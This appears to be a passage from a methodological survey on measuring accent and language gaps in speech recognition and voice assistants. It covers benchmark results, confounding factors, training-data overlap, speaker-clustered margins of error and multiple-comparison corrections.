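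The four smaller models answered between 3% and 5% of these open questions correctly from own-language speech, compared with 14% to 17% from accented English. To find the cause, Tonja and colleagues gave the models two simpler tasks. According to MBZUAI, Gemini correctly identified which of the 15 languages it was hearing 96% of the time, while the two Qwen models scored 2% and 4%, worse than guessing. When asked to transcribe the speech, the smaller models had word error rates from 85% to over 100%, so they were already failing to recognize the words before they needed any knowledge of the subject.

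More training data may fix much of this. Awobade and colleagues, who also ran the tests of African English described earlier, trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on three Nigerian languages and cut its word error rate by up to 54%.

### Speech models and cascades on Chinese dialects

A cascade depends on its recogniser knowing the language, so one might expect speech models to do better where recognition is poor. Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PolySpeech-100*, tested 22 systems on spoken reading comprehension in 110 languages and dialects. The system hears a passage, a question about it and four options. These are some of the scores:

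| System | 10 major languages | 19 Chinese dialects | 81 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model | 84.9% | 78.6% | 40.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, a speech model | 78.3% | 59.2% | 45.1% |
| Cascade of Qwen3-ASR and Qwen3 | 84.3% | 73.9% | 43.8% |
| Cascade of Qwen3-ASR and Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 72.4% | 43.9% |
| Cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 | 83.7% | 62.6% | 48.1% |

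Three open speech models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Fun-Audio-Chat and MiMo-Audio) beat the best cascade (speech recognition followed by a text model) on the dialects tested, including Cantonese and Sichuanese. Yang and colleagues conclude that processing audio directly preserves intonation and stress that a transcript loses.

That claim is stronger than the scores support. Several other speech models, including MiniCPM-o, did worse than the best cascade. Qwen2.5-Omni was 6.2 points ahead of the cascade with a text model from its own family on the dialects, but it was already 3.1 points ahead on the major languages, so only about half of its lead is related to dialect. Changing the recogniser made a bigger difference. With the same text model, the cascade scored 9.7 points higher on the dialects with Qwen3-ASR than with Whisper. On the less common languages, the cascade did better with Whisper than with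 Qwen3-ASR, and the Whisper version beat every open speech model.

A language model rewrote standard Chinese questions in each dialect, and the voice generator CosyVoice 3, rather than a person, read them out. Yang and colleagues then used speech recognisers to find clips with too many errors, and regenerated or dropped them. This could have removed the clips on which a cascade would have failed, which would make the speech models' real advantage larger than the scores suggest. The synthetic dialects may also be milder than the way people in Sichuan talk. Native speakers checked a sample, and scores on the benchmark's data correlated with scores on human recordings (r = 0.83), but a correlation can be high even if the synthetic speech is easier for every system.

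Typing the rewritten questions into the same models would show how much of the loss comes from dialect words rather than pronunciation. The less common languages need the same control. Qwen2.5-Omni's 40.2% could mean that it can't recognize spoken Zulu or Lao, or that it wouldn't understand them in writing either. These problems have different remedies.

### Failures that need a conversation

In all of these tests, the system answers one question at a time. A call takes several turns, and the agent can lose track of the language in any of them.

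*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests company voice agents on whole simulated conversations. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* expanded the benchmark to 213 scenarios in three domains, and *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2 December 2026) extended it beyond English. Moving a simulated call into another language changes the caller as well as the agent. If the software that plays the caller speaks worse Turkish than English, the agent will complete fewer Turkish calls even if it handles both languages equally well. Testers can check for this by having Turkish speakers listen to the simulated caller or make some of the calls themselves.

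Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, compares voice models in real conversations. Its Voice Showdown, which VentureBeat described at its launch in March 2026, gives people free use of leading voice models. For fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the app also gets a response from a second model and asks the user to pick the better one without knowing which model produced it. The chosen model then continues the conversation, so users have a reason to choose carefully. Users spoke more than 60 languages, and over a third of the comparisons were not in English.

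Some models often replied in English to people who weren't speaking it:

| Model | Share of non-English prompts answered in English |
|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | about 20% |
| GPT Realtime | about 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | about 7% |
| GPT-4o Audio | about 7% |

The newer GPT Realtime did this twice as often as the model it replaced, even in Hindi, Spanish and Turkish, which OpenAI officially supports. When one user spoke to it in a Nigerian language, it treated the speech as incoherent and suggested mental health support. Qwen 3 Omni identified the language as Nigerian.

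These rates add up over a call. If each turn had an independent 20% chance of an English reply, 67% of callers would get at least one in five turns, compared with 30% if the chance were 7%. Real turns aren't independent, and users sometimes want a reply in English, for example when practising the language. But a customer who speaks only Telugu can't continue the conversation after an English reply.

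Multiple-choice tests can't detect this failure. Tonja and colleagues, for example, asked models to answer with a letter from A to D, which looks the same in Igbo and English.

Short turns seem to be the riskiest. Trouble understanding the audio accounted for 38% of failures on prompts under ten seconds, whereas on prompts over 40 seconds the most common problem was the content of the answer. People on the phone to a bank often say short things, such as "yes", "sixty days" or the name of a shop. Content problems also made up a larger share of failures later in a conversation, rising from 23% on the first turn to 43% from the eleventh turn on.

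Voice Showdown is good evidence that these failures happen outside the laboratory, but it can't measure the language gap. People choose their own prompts, so Turkish and English speakers may ask for quite different things. Many users are annotators who work with Scale, and they probably know more English than most people who share their first language. The comparisons between models are fairer because both models receive the same recording. The best model depended on the language. When models answered aloud, GPT-4o Audio led in Arabic and Turkish, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio did best in French. These models have since had successors, so a company choosing one now would need new results.

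A tester can check for the same failures in a controlled test. The caller might ask in Telugu about the last sixty days, answer a follow-up question with a single word, then name a shop with an English name. After each turn, the tester records whether the reply was in Telugu and, separately, whether it was correct. It also helps to run the same script in accented English, because VentureBeat reports that models sometimes make the opposite mistake, mishearing a prompt and replying in a language the person wasn't speaking.

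## Deciding whether a measured gap is real

A measured accent gap may mean that the system handles one accent worse. It may also arise because the recordings differ in something besides accent, or because the tester happened to record a few people whose speech is unusually hard to transcribe.

### What can pass for an accent effect

| Difference between the groups | How it can create a gap | A check |
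|---|---|---|
| Microphone | One group uses headsets, the other old phones | Use the same equipment for everyone |
| Background noise | Noise masks words in one group's recordings | Rescore only the quiet recordings |
| Speaking rate | One group reads faster or more haltingly | Compare speakers with a similar pace |
| Reading skill | Misread words count as the software's errors | Correct the reference transcript by ear |
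| Wording | One group says harder sentences | Give everyone the same script |
| Topic | One group mentions more names and amounts | Use the same items, or score each topic separately |
| Age | One group includes more children or older people | Match the ages |
| Training data | The system has already seen one group's test material | Make new recordings for both groups |

Speakers' mood can also affect scores. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found that recognisers had more trouble with joyful or excited speech than with intense negative speech, so a group could score worse because it enjoyed the recording session more.

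Several of these differences can occur at once. For *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) recorded 57 people through a website. Each person read 21 set prompts and talked freely about one topic. OpenAI's Whisper Large had a WER of 38.15% on these recordings, compared with a published 3.00% on the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings.

Dahal and Dahal warn against reading the 35-point difference as the effect of a Nepali accent. They took the LibriSpeech figure from published documentation, so its scoring rules may differ from theirs, and normalisation alone can nearly halve a WER. The Nepali speakers also read different sentences on their own devices, and about half of the sessions had at least mild noise. An AI model wrote the reference transcripts for the free speech. Nearly four in five speakers were aged 18 to 30, and more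 than half worked in engineering or technology, so the result may not hold for other people in Nepal.

The accent probably accounts for some of the difference. But when everyone read the same paragraph in the Speech Accent Archive, the large version of Whisper's WER was only 3.3 points higher for second-language speakers than for first-language speakers. To isolate the effect of the Nepali accent, a tester would need people with the comparison accent to read the same prompts on the same website.

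### Matching the groups afterwards

If a dataset includes enough information about its speakers, a tester can look for such differences after recording. Herron, Richard and colleagues did this in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), using Fair-Speech, a collection of spoken commands from 593 people. The raw results look odd because recognisers had about twice the WER for men as for women, and a higher WER for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group, although voices change little in middle age.

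Herron and colleagues then compared only groups that matched on every recorded characteristic except one. The age and gender gaps disappeared. Men in the dataset were far more likely than women to be African American, which probably explains much of the gender gap. Black speakers still had a higher WER with all three recognisers tested. This gap also helped explain why second-language English speakers had seemed to do better than native speakers. Among the native speakers, only the Black speakers had a clearly higher WER.

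The odd result for age was a sign that the groups were badly balanced. Testers can build in a similar check by randomly splitting speakers of one accent into two halves. If a method often finds a "significant" gap between such halves, it will also find false gaps between accents.

Adjusting for a difference can also make a gap larger. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted the Fair-Speech results for background noise, and the disparity between ethnic groups grew by 15% on average because noise had been masking part of it. The adjustment didn't cover echo or distortion, which could still contribute to the disparity.

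Whether to adjust a measured gap depends on what the tester wants to know. If callers from one area mostly use old phones, a bank should adjust for phone type to isolate the effect of accent, but not to find out how well it serves those callers. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted results avoids confusion.

### Test material in the training data

A system may do well on a public test because it trained on the same material. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for sentences from the speech collections LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The Pile contained the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 test and development recordings (62%), and 10,388 of 32,796 in the English part of Common Voice (32%).

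To measure the effect, they trained language models with and without some of the LibriSpeech books and connected them to a speech encoder. The models trained on the books gave sentences from them higher probabilities, but the error rates changed little. On these sentences, WER fell from 3.94% to 3.50% in the easier test set and rose from 6.85% to 6.97% in the harder one. Such overlap is therefore unlikely to explain much of a 35-point gap. However, the experiment tested only overlap in text, and a recogniser trained on the test recordings might gain more.

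If both accent groups read the same sentences from a system's training data, both groups' scores can rise. Comparing an old public collection in one accent with new recordings in another is riskier, because overlap with the training data can raise only the first group's score.

Developers often keep their training data secret. For these cases, *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a quiz in which a model is given a test sentence and a paraphrase of it. If the model keeps picking the original, the test may have been in its training data. But it might also pick the original because it sounds more natural, so testing on new recordings is safer.

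### Why 690 recordings can be worth 177

Recordings from one speaker are not independent. They share a voice, a microphone, a room and a way of reading, so if a system fails on one of them, it is more likely to fail on the next. A correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a speaker. It is 0 if one recording says nothing about the speaker's others, and 1 if each speaker's recordings all succeed or all fail. With m recordings per speaker and n in total:

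effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose each of two accent groups has 23 speakers, roughly the average group size in CavaBench. Each speaker makes 30 requests, and about 78% of requests succeed. If ρ is 0.1, the 690 recordings in each group carry as much information as 690 / 3.9 = 177 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is

margin = 1.96 × √[2 × 0.78 × 0.22 / effective number]

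Treating all 690 recordings as independent gives a margin of about 4.4 points. With only 177 independent observations, the margin is 8.6 points. A tester using the smaller margin would call a 6-point gap significant, even though chance could easily explain it.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and testers should estimate ρ from their own results. The margin would be 6.8 points if ρ were 0.05 and 11.4 points if it were 0.2.

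Recording more people helps much more than recording the same people for longer:

| Speakers per group | Recordings each | Total per group | Effective number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 30 | 690 | 177 | 8.6 points |
| 23 | 60 | 1,380 | 200 | 8.1 points |
| 46 | 15 | 690 | 288 | 6.8 points |
| 46 | 30 | 1,380 | 354 | 6.1 points |

However many requests the 23 speakers made, the margin would never fall below about 7.6 points.

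In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated comparisons between two recognisers, with recordings in blocks of 30 and a correlation of 0.1 within each block. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore this correlation, contained the true difference only 69.2% of the time. On real recordings of meetings, taking the blocks into account made the standard error 2.3 times as large.

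Herron and colleagues work out how many speakers a test needs:

speakers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and δ is the gap the tester wants to detect. 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If σ is 15 points, a 10-point gap needs about 35 speakers per group, and a 5-point gap needs about 141. (The paper describes its test as one-sided, which would need only about 28 speakers per group for the 10-point gap.) Many accent groups in public collections have far fewer speakers.

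### Choosing a significance test

A paired test is the right choice when two systems process the same recordings, or when one system receives the same items in two forms. Suppose two voice assistants handle the same 690 requests. Both succeed on 508 and both fail on 94. The new assistant alone succeeds on 58, and the old one alone on 30, so the new one is 4.1 points ahead. If the tester treats the scores as separate samples, the margin is 4.2 points and the lead is inconclusive. A paired test uses the disagreements, b = 58 and c = 30:

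margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = 2.6 points

The lead now looks clear, although the tester still has to account for repeated speakers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions. Both models tend to struggle with the same hard questions, so pairing cancels out much of the chance variation.

For an accent gap, the tester can pair the items but not the speakers, because each person is in only one group. In the example with 23 speakers per group, even perfect pairing of items would only reduce the margin from 8.6 to 7.6 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from which people took part. If human listeners rate the speech, each listener can hear both accents. *Lost in Transcription* gave each participant only one accent and acknowledges that this made subtle effects harder to detect.

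Resampling by speaker is a simple way to get an interval for an accent gap when the groups are already well matched:

1. Draw 23 speakers at random from each group, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the recordings of each speaker drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

This method needs a reasonable number of speakers. L2-ARCTIC has only four per accent, which is too few to show how much speakers vary.

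A statistical model is more useful when the groups differ in age or noise, or when speakers recorded different items. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, fit a model of the number of word errors. With an added term for the item, it looks like this:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + accent + speaker + item + other factors

The speaker term accounts for some people being harder to transcribe than others, whatever their accent, and the item term accounts for similar differences between sentences. The accent term estimates how much the error rate differs between accents after adjusting for the other terms. A logistic model can include the same terms when each request either succeeds or fails.

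Liu and colleagues show why the speaker term matters by comparing men and women in LibriSpeech's two test sets. When the analysis left out the term, men had a significantly lower WER than women in one set (a ratio of 0.86) and a significantly higher one in the other (1.34). Neither difference was significant once the term was included. The sets had only 40 and 33 speakers, so a few unusual voices could have produced both results.

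They also simulated two groups with no real gap, in which a nuisance factor raised errors by 11%. When the factor affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's, an ordinary comparison falsely found a significant gap 83.3% of the time. Including the factor in the model reduced that rate to 5.1%, about the rate expected by chance.

A statistical model can adjust only for factors that the tester records and includes. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced Fair-Speech, used a model with a speaker term but examined characteristics such as age and gender one at a time. The analysis therefore accounted for multiple recordings from the same speaker, but not for the link between gender and ethnicity in the data.

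The item term matters most when the tester wants to draw conclusions about requests outside the test. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. A bank that has 200 test requests but expects thousands of different ones from customers needs to know accuracy on the wider range.

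An item term can also let the effect of pronunciation vary between words. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) used one this way to test whether reduced pronunciations, in which speakers weaken or drop sounds, cause more errors. Without this flexibility, a few common words that a recogniser handles badly could look like a general problem with the accent.

### Correcting for many comparisons

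If a system performs equally well on 20 accents and the comparison accent, testing each of the 20 separately at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The tester therefore needs a stricter rule. The p-values below are invented. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Accent | p-value | Limit, Holm | Limit, Benjamini-Hochberg |
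|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Lagos | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Manila | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Mumbai | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Cardiff | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four gaps are significant. Holm's method goes down the list until a p-value exceeds its limit, which leaves only Glasgow and Lagos as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that gap and every gap above it in the list as significant, which adds Manila.

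Holm limits the chance of making even one false claim, which suits a public statement that a product fails particular speakers. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of reported gaps that are false. It is better for screening many accents to decide which to study further, and *VIBE* used it for its 120 main tests of accent and gender bias.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those that showed no significant difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies both methods to all pairs of models, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

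Dividing speakers into ever smaller groups has the same danger. When Herron and colleagues split Fair-Speech by every recorded characteristic at once, Whisper had its highest WER on a small group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although its WER for Native Hawaiians overall was much lower than for Black speakers. The small group's result may reflect a real problem or chance, and only testing new speakers from that group could show which.

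### Whether users notice the gap

A gap can be statistically reliable and still make little difference to users. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on 20 existing speech datasets predicted people's preferences. They collected 7,500 interactions from 484 people in the US, who asked questions aloud, read answers from two unnamed systems and chose the better one.

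No single dataset predicted users' preferences well. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a dataset ranks the systems in the same order as users do and −1 if the order is reversed. The highest value was 0.33. With six systems, that means the dataset and the users agreed on 10 of the 15 pairs. Even together, the benchmark scores explained only 30% of the variation in preferences.

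The most popular system was a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3, although GPT-4o led on more benchmarks. In a sample of 100 explanations, 31% mentioned the answer's level of detail and 11% mentioned accuracy. Most requests didn't depend on how the person spoke, so a well-written answer mattered more than a detailed analysis of the voice.

This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't show that accent gaps are unimportant, because the study compared systems rather than groups of speakers. With only six systems, it could also have missed a fairly strong relationship. One of the two datasets that did predict preferences tested whether models could guess speakers' ages, and every model did worse than chance, so that result may mean little.

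A follow-up study, *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), found closer agreement. In it, 776 people each talked to one of seven models for ten minutes, and average satisfaction had a correlation of 0.85 with overall benchmark scores. With only seven models, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Poor speech recognition came up in only 8.7% of dissatisfied cases, compared with 42.8% for robotic speech, and Gan and colleagues conclude that speech recognition is largely solved. But all their participants were native English speakers from the US, so the finding is weak evidence about callers from Kathmandu or Glasgow.

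The link between accuracy and satisfaction may depend on accent. *Lost in Transcription* cites research in which people found equally accurate subtitles more helpful when the speaker had a non-standard accent. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) argues that tests of bias should also examine users' experiences and the emotional impact of errors. For example, a bank could have speakers from each group make real calls, then ask them how much effort the call took and whether they would use the system again.

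### What a report must state

Readers need the following information before they can believe an accent gap:

- the comparison accent, how the tester assigned accent labels, and whether the voices are human or synthetic
- the number of speakers in each group and the number of recordings per speaker
- whether both groups said the same words, and how they differed in age, equipment, noise and speaking rate
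- the exact system, version and settings, and the scoring rules
- each group's score, and the gap in percentage points with a 95% interval that allows for repeated speakers
- every accent, system and measure compared, and the correction used
- whether the test text or recordings were public before the system's training ended
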